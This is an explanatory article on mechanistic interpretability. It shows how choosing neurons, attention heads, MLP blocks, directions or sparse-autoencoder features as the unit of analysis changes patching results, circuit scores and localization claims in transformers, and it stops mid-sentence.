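# How the choice of analysis unit changes conclusions in model internals research

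## The parts of a language model and how a behavior is traced to them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Researchers record the numbers a trained model produces internally while it processes a text, alter some of them, and observe what happens to the output. They usually conclude that particular parts of the model produce a behavior or carry a piece of information, which is called a localization claim. For example, they might claim that one attention head copies a name to the end of a sentence, or that a few hundred neurons make a verb agree with its subject.

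Every claim of this kind depends on what researchers choose to count as one part, the unit of analysis. The trained network does not determine that choice. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) sorts causal research on neural networks by the unit each study used, from single neurons up to whole layers, and notes that many studies never explicitly define their unit.

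### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a capable model continues with "Rome". A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose here that each of the four words is one token. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The model uses the last token's updated vector to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

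The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, and both read from the stream and add their output to it. If r(i) is the stream after layer i, a(i) what the attention block adds and m(i) what the MLP block adds, then

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where r(0) is the token's initial vector, its embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the stream to a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever a block writes stays there unless a later block removes it. The final vector is a plain sum, and the logits are close to a linear function of it (a normalization step complicates this slightly). A researcher can therefore ask how much each term contributed to the logit of "Rome".

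An attention block consists of several attention heads, which independently add their outputs to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model often studied in this research, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions, and they do so in two separable operations. The first determines which positions the head reads from. The head computes a query vector at the position it writes to and a key vector at every position up to and including that one. A softmax then turns the dot products of the query with the keys into attention weights that add up to 1. The second operation determines what the head copies. The head computes a value vector at each of these positions, averages the vectors using the attention weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. At the last token of the example,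 "in", a head might place 0.9 of its weight on "Colosseum" and write a vector that raises the logit of "Rome". Another head with the same attention weights could copy different information from "Colosseum", such as the fact that it is a noun.

The MLP block works on each position separately. For an input h it computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

The matrix W₁ expands the vector, typically to about four times its length. The nonlinearity σ acts on each entry of the result on its own, in the simplest case by setting negative values to zero, and W₂, the down-projection, brings the vector back to the width of the stream. The entries between σ and W₂ are the neurons. Each neuron responds to one pattern in the stream, a row of W₁, and adds one fixed vector, a column of W₂, in proportion to its activation. A block's output is therefore exactly the sum of what its neurons write, plus a constant.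 (Many newer models multiply two such expansions together before the down-projection, which leaves this last fact intact.)

Papers use the word "neuron" in different senses. Mueller and colleagues, and Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use it for any single coordinate of a layer's or block's output. Those coordinates lie after the down-projection, where no nonlinearity acts on them individually, so they are not a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the stricter sense given above and traces circuits through the entries between σ and W₂.

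A model's components are its attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the parts that the architecture defines, and they are far fewer than its neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

### Why researchers looked beyond neurons and heads

Some neurons stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, which means they play several unrelated roles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Heads and whole blocks usually have an even wider range of roles. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five input properties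 in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, as directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so a fully active property makes each neighbor look about 31% active (the cosine of 72 degrees). This error rarely matters because two properties seldom occur together. With more dimensions, a network can store many more properties for the same amount of error, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially.

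If a model stores concepts this way, a list of its neurons will be a list of mixtures of concepts, and the individual concepts will lie along other directions. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far the toy result carries over to real networks, and the question is still not settled. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise when concepts don't outnumber neurons.

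A direction is a line in activation space, the space of all values that a vector inside the model can take. It need not align with a coordinate axis; a neuron is the special case in which it aligns with one axis of the MLP's hidden layer. If v is a vector of length 1 along the direction, the dot product v·h measures how much of the direction an activation h contains, and adding a positive multiple of v to h increases that amount. A researcher could get a candidate direction for the Colosseum prompt by averaging the residual stream over many prompts about Italian landmarks and subtracting the average over many prompts about French ones. Several directions span a subspace, which is useful for information that a single number cannot represent.

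Subtraction works only for someone who already knows which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, proposes directions without such a list. It writes an activation as

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where the v's are the dictionary's directions, most of the f's are zero, b is a constant, and ε is the error, whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild. One entry of the dictionary, with its activation f, is a feature. So is one entry of a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that imitates what an MLP block computes from its input. On the Colosseum prompt, one feature might be active on Roman monuments and another on Italian cities. Many authors use the word more loosely. Barez and colleagues define a feature as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing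 on it, and Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, leaned toward one of three definitions without committing themselves to it.

A circuit is a small part of the network, described as a graph, that is thought to produce a behavior. Its nodes can be any of the units above, and its edges are the connections through which one unit influences another. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Marks and colleagues build circuits from SAE features and error terms, and Arora and colleagues build them from neurons. For the Colosseum prompt, a component circuit might run from an early MLP block at "Colosseum", through a head that carries its output to "in", and on to the logits, while a feature circuit might run from "Colosseum" through "Rome"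 to "name an Italian city". A claim to have found "the circuit" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the nodes.

### Swapping activations and measuring the change

Activation patching is the standard test of a localization claim. It uses a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differ in a chosen respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which the researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the other while replacing one unit's activation with the saved value. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual. If replacing a unit's activation in the Colosseum run with its value from the Louvre run shifts the output from "Rome" toward "Paris", the unit carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher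 repeats this for each unit of interest.

The procedure is the same for every unit except for what the researcher overwrites. Whole-state patching copies the entire vector at a site, such as the residual stream at one layer and position. For a neuron, the researcher replaces a single number. For a direction v, the researcher changes only the part of the activation along v, replacing h with h + (v·h′ − v·h)v, where h′ is the saved activation. For a feature, the researcher changes the coefficient f and can leave the error term alone. Path patching changes a single edge by passing the new value to one downstream unit while the others still get the old one.

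To measure the change, most studies use the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose it is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt, and patching one head lowers it to 1 on the Colosseum prompt. That head then accounts for 3 of the 8 points. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most because components add to the stream and hence, roughly, to the logit difference. By contrast, the same 2-logit increase can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, in part because it exposes components that push against the right answer. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the Mary-and-John sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The measure can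 mislead when the model favors the wrong answer, because damage that merely flattens the model's predictions shrinks that answer's lead and so can look like an improvement.

Patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching finds where the model represents the language of the text. If the two prompts are "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of", it finds where the model selects which fact to report. Patching does not detect parts of the model that do the same work on both prompts, such as whatever establishes that a place name comes next.

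It also matters which run receives the patch. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) shows which units are necessary for the behavior, while copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) shows which are sufficient to restore it. These can differ, for example, when a unit C promotes "Rome" only if A and B are both intact. Noising A alone then breaks the behavior, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough for C, noising A alone has no effect because B is still intact, but denoising A alone restores the behavior. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copy the name only when an ablation has disabled the heads that normally do so. Testing one unit at a time therefore understates the importance of any unit with a backup.

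Ablation removes a unit without a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because 0 is an arbitrary value, later parts of the network may rely on the average activation as a constant, and zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation removes what varies across the reference prompts and keeps what they share, so the choice of reference set affects what is removed. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), one set of 189 heads scored +1.26 on one type of label when the other heads were set to resampled values, and +1.62 when they were set to averages.

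Patching costs one run of the model per unit, which is affordable for a thousand components and painful for 300,000 neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the metric m changes with a unit's activation a:

estimated effect = (a in the corrupted run − a in the clean run) × ∂m/∂a.

Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this number for every unit, but the estimate assumes that m responds linearly to a. Suppose m stays at 0 until a exceeds 1 and then rises by the same amount as a, and that a is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. The true effect of the patch is −2, but the gradient at 3 is 1 and a changes by −3, so the estimate is −3. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over points between the two values of a. The average here is 2/3, which gives the correct estimate of −2. Relevance patching, the method of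 *RelP* (2025), replaces the gradient with a coefficient computed in a single backward pass, which preserves the total score as it is passed back from each layer to the one before.

These shortcuts do not always select the same parts. Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same examples with relevance patching and with a version of integrated gradients, and the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For a given task, the two component circuits shared 23% of the components that appeared in either. Researchers who change the unit and the attribution method at the same time therefore cannot tell which change altered their results.

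### Scoring a circuit

Once a researcher has kept the highest-scoring units, it remains to ask how much of the behavior they account for. Let m(M) be the intact model's average logit difference over a set of prompts, m(C) the value after mean ablation of everything outside the circuit C, and m(∅) the value after mean ablation of every candidate unit. Marks and colleagues then define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

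With m(M) = 4.5, m(∅) = 0.5 and m(C) = 3.7, faithfulness is 3.2/4.0, or 0.8. That would be a respectable result, since Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behavior. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely. The 189 heads mentioned above, for example, did better alone than the full model.

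A faithful circuit may still be one of two routes to the same output. To check, the researcher ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, M∖C:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

The name "completeness" is confusing because the best score is 0. If the rest of the model reaches a logit difference of 1.3, completeness is 0.8/4.0 = 0.2, and most of the behavior is gone. If it reaches 3.3, completeness is 0.7, which means the circuit can do the task but the model hardly depends on it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reverses the scale with a "kill" score, which reaches 1 when patching the circuit does as much damage as patching the whole pool of candidates.

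Removing any sizable part of a network tends to hurt it, though, so damage needs a point of comparison. Li and Subramani use a control, a random set of units outside the circuit that matches it in number and type:

necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model.

If the model scores 90% intact, 81% without the control set and 27% without the circuit, necessity is (81 − 27)/90, or 0.6. Barez and colleagues define necessity as one minus the ratio of ablated to intact performance, which is 0.7 here, and recommend comparing the circuit with random components as a separate step. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats necessity and completeness as a single measure. Anyone comparing two studies therefore has to check the formulas used in each.

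None of these scores depends on the kind of node in the circuit, so researchers can use them to compare units, but very different graphs can score equally well. Suppose one researcher traces the Colosseum prompt with heads and MLP blocks, another with neurons and a third with features, and all three circuits reach a faithfulness of 0.8. Their lists of parts cannot match, but some agreement follows from arithmetic. An MLP block's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so if a few neurons in one layer carry the landmark's city, patching the whole block should also have an effect, unless its other neurons cancel it. This guarantee is weaker for features because of the error term. Arithmetic cannot settle whether the researchers should also agree on the intermediate steps, the layer where the city first appears, or whether the same parts serve unrelated prompts.

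## How a change of basis can change the answer

Two correct analyses of a network can disagree even when its hidden state has only two numbers. Let the state be h = (h₁, h₂) and the output be z = w·h with w = (1, 1), so z = h₁ + h₂. Suppose switching from the corrupted prompt to the clean one changes the state by Δ = (3, −1), which raises the output by 2.

A researcher who patches the two coordinates one at a time finds that the first raises z by 3 and the second lowers it by 1. The natural conclusion is that one unit promotes the answer and another opposes it. A second researcher turns the axes by 45 degrees and patches along u₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and u₂ = (−1, 1)/√2 instead. Patching along any direction v of length 1 changes z by

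(v·Δ)(w·v),

which is how far the state moves along v, multiplied by how sensitive the output is to v. For u₁ this is √2 × √2 = 2. For u₂ it is −2√2 × 0 = 0. One unit now does everything and the other does nothing, although the idle one changes twice as much as the one that works.

Neither researcher has made a mistake. If h and w rotate together, their dot product stays the same, so z does too. This property, called rotation invariance, means the function gives no reason to prefer either pair of axes. The two effects add up to 2 for every perpendicular pair, but the split depends on which pair the researcher chooses. At about 58 degrees, for example, each unit contributes 1.

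If the axes are not perpendicular, as in most learned dictionaries, the credit a direction receives also depends on the other directions in the dictionary. The change (3, −1) equals 4 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 1), so in a dictionary with those two directions, (1, 0) is credited with raising z by 4 and (1, 1) with lowering it by 2. In the original axes, (1, 0) was credited with raising z by only 3, and the difference arises because the other direction changed.

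### When a rotation is no longer free

Suppose the network now applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to each coordinate before the readout. The state starts at (0, 0) and moves to (3, −1). In the original axes, the ReLU keeps the 3 and replaces the −1 with 0, so z = 3. In the rotated axes, the same state has coordinates (√2, −2√2). Applying the ReLU there leaves (√2, 0), which is the point (1, 1) in the original axes, so z = 2. The rotation therefore produces a different function, and rotating the readout weights can't restore the original function.

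A basis is privileged when the architecture applies an operation whose result depends on the axes. Researchers usually expect that training will then tend to align meaningful quantities with those axes, since each coordinate has its own nonlinearity. The architecture does not guarantee this, and a neuron in a privileged basis can still be polysemantic. A ReLU also does not fix the scale or order of the axes. Doubling a coordinate before the ReLU and halving it afterwards has no effect, and neither does changing the order of the coordinates.

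Researchers can still patch along rotated directions in the ReLU network, but the separate effects no longer add up to the total change in z. The u₁ part of the change moves the state to (1, 1), which gives z = 2. The u₂ part moves it to (2, −2), which also gives z = 2. These effects sum to 4, but the actual rise is 3. Along the original axes, the effects are 3 and 0, which sum to the actual rise.

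Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tried the same thing on a real network, an image classifier with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to a layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained all the later ones, then repeated this for the next layer. The later layers of a purely linear network could learn to undo the rotation, but those of the classifier could not, and accuracy fell about as far as it did when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

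### Which axes a transformer fixes

The neurons of an MLP block are the clearest privileged basis in a transformer, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Some newer models also multiply two expansions together, and rotating the axes changes the result of that multiplication too (Bento and Seabra, *GaugeQuant*, 2026). In these models, both the nonlinearity and the multiplication tie the computation to individual neurons.

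The residual stream is different. Every block reads from it through one matrix and writes to it through another, and Elhage and colleagues observed in their *Mathematical Framework* that one can rotate the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. To see why, take an MLP block F(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), leaving out the constants, and a rotation Q. Give the block the rotated input Qx, and replace W₁ with W₁Qᵀ and W₂ with QW₂. Since QᵀQ is the identity, the rotation cancels before it reaches σ, and the block's output is QF(x). The updated stream is

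Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)),

which is the old stream in new axes. The next block can undo the rotation in the same way, and so can the final step that computes the logits.

Many models normalize the input to each block with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation leaves that number unchanged. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, but engineers can move these scales into the neighboring weight matrices before rotating. *QuaRot* (2024) does this to rotate the activations of working language models without changing their output. The older LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, though engineers can rewrite such a model in an equivalent RMSNorm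 form. Apart from this exception, the architecture gives coordinate 500 of the stream no more significance than a random direction. The same applies to an MLP block's output, which may be why Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units to build circuits from MLP outputs as from neurons.

Attention heads fall in between. Each head averages its value vectors with its own attention weights, so a rotation that mixed the values of two heads would change the result. The architecture therefore makes each head a distinct unit and fixes which dimensions belong to it, often 64 or 128 of them. It does not fix the individual coordinates within a head, because one can rotate all of the head's value vectors and cancel the rotation in its output matrix. Queries and keys have a similar freedom, since only their dot products matter. Bento and Seabra note, however, that in models that encode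 position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates, only rotations within those pairs remain free. Heads are separate only inside the attention block, because two heads may write to overlapping directions in the residual stream.

### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

Contrary to this reasoning, a trained residual stream looks different in different sets of axes. Tim Dettmers had reported that a few coordinates in large models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in the test text. Such large values would be unexpected if features pointed in random directions, because each feature would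 then contribute only about 1/36 of its size (one over the square root of 1,280) to a typical coordinate.

They also used kurtosis, which needs no threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Many features in random directions would produce a roughly normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis is higher when a few values are extreme. The stream's kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

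LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers in the residual stream, but they persisted in a model trained with a version of RMSNorm that works the same way however the axes are rotated. Rounding error was another candidate, because computers add numbers of very different sizes imprecisely, but rotating every matrix of the trained model barely changed its loss. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was about 3, as in a normal distribution. When all blocks shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared in the axes in which the blocks did their computation. The model evidently doesn't need outliers in the stream to work well, but something in training produces them wherever the blocks share a set of axes.

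Developers train most transformers with Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's update using a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces Adam's dependence on the choice of axes to this squaring. Suppose the gradient is (3, −1). On its first step, Adam in effect divides each coordinate by its absolute value, which gives (1, −1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (√2, −2√2). The division again gives (1, −1), but in the original axes this is the vector (√2, 0), which points 45 degrees away from the first update. Plain gradient descent would move along (3, −1) in both cases.

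Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination. Later experiments tested it by changing the optimizer. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice to the same loss, which took gradient descent with momentum about 16 times as many steps as Adam. The model's kurtosis ended more than 100 above the normal value with Adam, but stayed at about the normal value throughout with gradient descent. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with gradient descent. Their gradient-descent model predicted text less well, so that comparison alone would be weak evidence. But they also built a variant of Adam that keeps its running averages of gradients in rotated axes, and it removed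 the outliers without hurting performance. These results make a strong case that Adam is the main cause.

A coordinate can therefore stand out because of how the model was trained, even if it represents nothing in the text. Kaul and colleagues suspect this is true of the outliers, since the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input. Adam is also sensitive to the basis inside attention heads. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys within each head. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

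### The first experiments, in vision networks

The debate over whether individual units are special predates transformers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues collected the held-out images that most strongly activated individual units in image classifiers. The images for a given unit usually had something in common, such as a round stroke in the lower half of a handwritten digit. They then did the same for random directions (random weighted combinations of the units in a layer), and these images seemed to belong together just as well. Judging the images by eye, they concluded that the activation space as a whole carries the meaning, and that the individual units are no better than a random basis for studying it.

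In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts that units detected instead of relying on pictures. They used images in which the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, such as colors, textures, objects and scenes, were labeled. For each unit, they selected the 0.5% of image locations with the highest activation and compared them with the region labeled for each concept. The score was the area in both regions divided by the area in either, and a unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04. They tested a 256-unit layer of AlexNet, a scene classifier. A random rotation of the layer's basis reduced the number of distinct concepts detected by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

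The rotation destroyed no information, because the next layer could undo it exactly. For *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the layers above on both the rotated and the original units, and reached 51.7% and 51.9% accuracy respectively. This is compatible with the failed retraining that Brown and colleagues observed, because Brown and colleagues rotated values just before a nonlinearity, whereas Zhou and colleagues rotated values that the next layer multiplies by a weight matrix.

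The two results on meaning are compatible because they concern different parts of a unit's range. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few images at the top of that range, while Bau and colleagues scored each unit over the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues found cases that fit both results. For example, the top images for one rotated direction consistently showed heads, but its score over all the images was lower than that of the best single unit. For most concepts, the single units did better on both measures. The 80% figure is limited because a direction gets no credit for detecting something missing from the list of 1,197 concepts, but it seems unlikely that rotation would mostly turn detectors of listed concepts into detectors of unlisted ones. The count is better evidence than the top images, and it favors the original units in the layer that Bau and colleagues tested.

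### Location, division and meaning

A change of unit can alter where researchers find an effect, how they divide it among parts, and what they take the parts to mean. Rotating the basis at one site cannot change the location. In the two-dimensional example, patching the whole state raises z by 2 in any basis, so researchers using different bases still agree that the information is at that layer and token. A different kind of unit can change the location. Suppose the MLP block in layer 3 writes the Colosseum's city into the residual stream, where it stays until a head in layer 9 copies it to the last token. Patching MLP blocks then points to layer 3, while patching a direction in the stream works equally well at layers 4 to 8. A researcher who tested only layer 6 might well report that the model stores the city there.

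The division among parts is much less stable, as the splits of 3 and −1, 2 and 0, and 1 and 1 show. Some scores can change even when the list of parts stays the same. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplied each head's query weights by a constant and divided its key weights by the same constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Kim then ranked the heads by the size of the gradients with respect to their weights. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, the top three heads before and after rescaling typically had one head in common. In one model, removing 22 heads according to each ranking gave accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%, although the two sets differed in only four heads. The rescaling does not affect patching. It does not affect attribution patching either, because multiplying the gradient by the change in activation cancels the constant.

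A rotation can change what a network's axes mean without changing its performance, as it did in AlexNet. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied the rotation test to 12 language models. They tested separately whether the same axes recur in independently trained models and whether axes match concepts people can name. The first question can be tested without deciding what any axis means. To do this, they paired each coordinate in one model with its most correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 in the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also matched linguistic properties, such as grammaticality and emotional tone, better than randomly rotated ones did.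 In both tests, the original axes fell well short of the best rotation the researchers could find.

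## The case for attention heads and MLP blocks

Attention heads and MLP blocks are already part of the architecture, and their outputs add up exactly in the residual stream. Even *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), which argues for a learned dictionary, starts from this sum to explain why researchers can examine heads one at a time.

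The heads of an attention layer together account for its whole output, while learned units such as sparse autoencoder (SAE) features only approximate it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on each attention layer of GPT-2 small. Replacing a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction preserved between 76% and 99% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, depending on the layer. Identifying heads also requires no extra training, so two researchers studying the same model start from the same list of parts.

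GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so ablating each one in turn is easy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 50,000 head ablations on 34 transformers at various stages of training. Only a full search can show that no other component has as large an effect when removed alone. But removing a head alone can understate its importance, because backup heads may take over its role, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 heads, has 523,776.

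MLP blocks are as exact as heads and even fewer, but researchers can rarely say what a whole block does. Each block in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, and the same blocks tend to matter for many tasks. Li and Subramani found that the vast majority of components shared between circuits for different tasks are MLP blocks, while heads are mainly among the components specific to one task. The claim that components have recognizable roles therefore depends mostly on heads. *HydraHead* (2026) calls heads "meaningful functional units" and cites earlier work that found heads specialized for position, syntax and rare words, and that could delete most of the others with little loss in performance.

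### How an induction head works

The best-known role is that of the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Consider the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The basic mechanism takes two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. At "Sally", it writes the information that the previous token was "Aunt".
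2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head forms a query that looks for positions whose previous token was "Aunt". The key at "Sally" now contains this information, so their dot product is large and the head attends to "Sally".
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Sally".

The second head's keys depend on the first head's output, so the mechanism needs at least two layers. Researchers have found it in two-layer models without MLP blocks, but not in one-layer models. It works for any pair of tokens because the heads apply a rule rather than look up memorized phrases.

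Olsson and colleagues ran each model on a sequence of random tokens that repeats, and called a head an induction head if it did both prefix matching and copying. Prefix matching means the head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Copying means its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. When they removed these heads from small models, the models lost much of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of that ability was only correlational.

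Induction heads also remain in a circuit when the inputs change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits found on inputs from different frequency bands. The core shared by all the circuits included every induction head in Pythia-1b and seven out of eight in Pythia-410m.

In a larger model, the role is still recognizable but less tidy. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) examined the Aunt Sally prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku by writing each head's queries and keys as sums of SAE features. The heads that copied "Sally" matched partly on features for any name and partly on features for names of aunts and uncles, so the match depended on meaning as well as on the repeated token. Suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features in these heads' keys made the model predict generic aunt names instead. But the researchers had to intervene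 on 3–10% of all heads to get this effect. They suspect that other heads compensate, because intervening on fewer than half as many was enough when the other heads' attention was frozen.

### Large effects from a few heads

Recent ablation studies have found behaviors that depend on very few heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Setting the output of five heads to zero lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 60.5 percentage points, but lowered its average on four general benchmarks by only 1 point. In Llama 3.1 8B, the loss on GSM8K was 40.6 points, and zeroing two heads alone caused a loss of 35 points. An earlier study of arithmetic found that one of these two heads tends to attend to the first number in a sum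 and the other to the second.

Searching for the best five heads one after another takes 5,120 evaluations of Llama 3.1 8B. Bair and colleagues reduced this to a few hundred or fewer by removing many heads at once. If y lists the accuracies measured in these tests, their model is, apart from a constant,

y = Φx + ε,

where each row of Φ records which heads a test removed, x is the effect of each head, and ε is whatever the sum of separate effects fails to explain. A regression that favors zeros can estimate x from few tests if only a few heads matter. With 100 evaluations, the method found five heads whose removal cost 48.4 points on GSM8K, compared with 55.4 for the full search. Because it treats effects as additive, though, it can miss heads that back each other up.

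The size of the effect varies. Removing the top five code heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on a programming benchmark by 11.7 points. The heads that Bair and colleagues localized are necessary for a skill but not sufficient. A model that kept the task's heads but lost most of the others performed poorly, so much of the skill is elsewhere.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports even stronger concentration. It compares Pythia, a family of open research models, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and counts how many ablations it takes to cause 80% of the possible damage to a task.

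| Task | Pythia 160M / 1.4B / 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B / 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the right name | 5 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Continuing repeated random tokens | cannot do the task / 22 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
| Recalling facts known to all models in the family | 135 / 50 / 93 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

(For the smallest Qwen model, the paper's text mentions eight ablations for factual recall, although its results table gives one.)

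Venkatesh attributes the difference to the attention design. Each Pythia head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which six or seven heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. Removing a shared set disables every head in the group, so in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has two groups per layer, removing one set removes half of a layer's attention.

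This makes the raw counts hard to compare, because the "head" that Venkatesh ablates is a larger unit in Qwen than in Pythia. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 56 groups, and Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads. As a share of available units, name prediction takes 1.8% in Qwen and 0.5% in Pythia, and continuing random tokens takes 11% in Qwen and 6% in Pythia. By this measure, Pythia is more concentrated on both tasks. Only factual recall is still more concentrated in Qwen, at 1.8% against 13% in Pythia. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and methods.

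A second difficulty is that if many tasks need a component, removing it will make it look like the circuit for whichever task the researcher tests. Bair and colleagues found several such "universal heads", mostly in the first two layers. Removing one of them from Llama 3.1 8B lowers performance by 81.3 points on math and 63.4 on code. They also found one in the first layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. The head that Venkatesh identifies as most important for factual recall in that model is in the same layer and, by the model's numbering, the same group. Venkatesh's control removed a random head from a middle layer, which cannot rule out that the factual recall head is also needed for many tasks. The math heads are better evidence of localization because Bair and colleagues checked that removing them left other abilities intact.

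### One head, several roles

A head can be exact as a part and still not do one thing. Kissane and colleagues tested this by inspecting all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They had trained each SAE on the outputs of all 12 heads in a layer, joined end to end, so every feature's direction d divides into 12 pieces, one per head. They scored head k's share of a feature as

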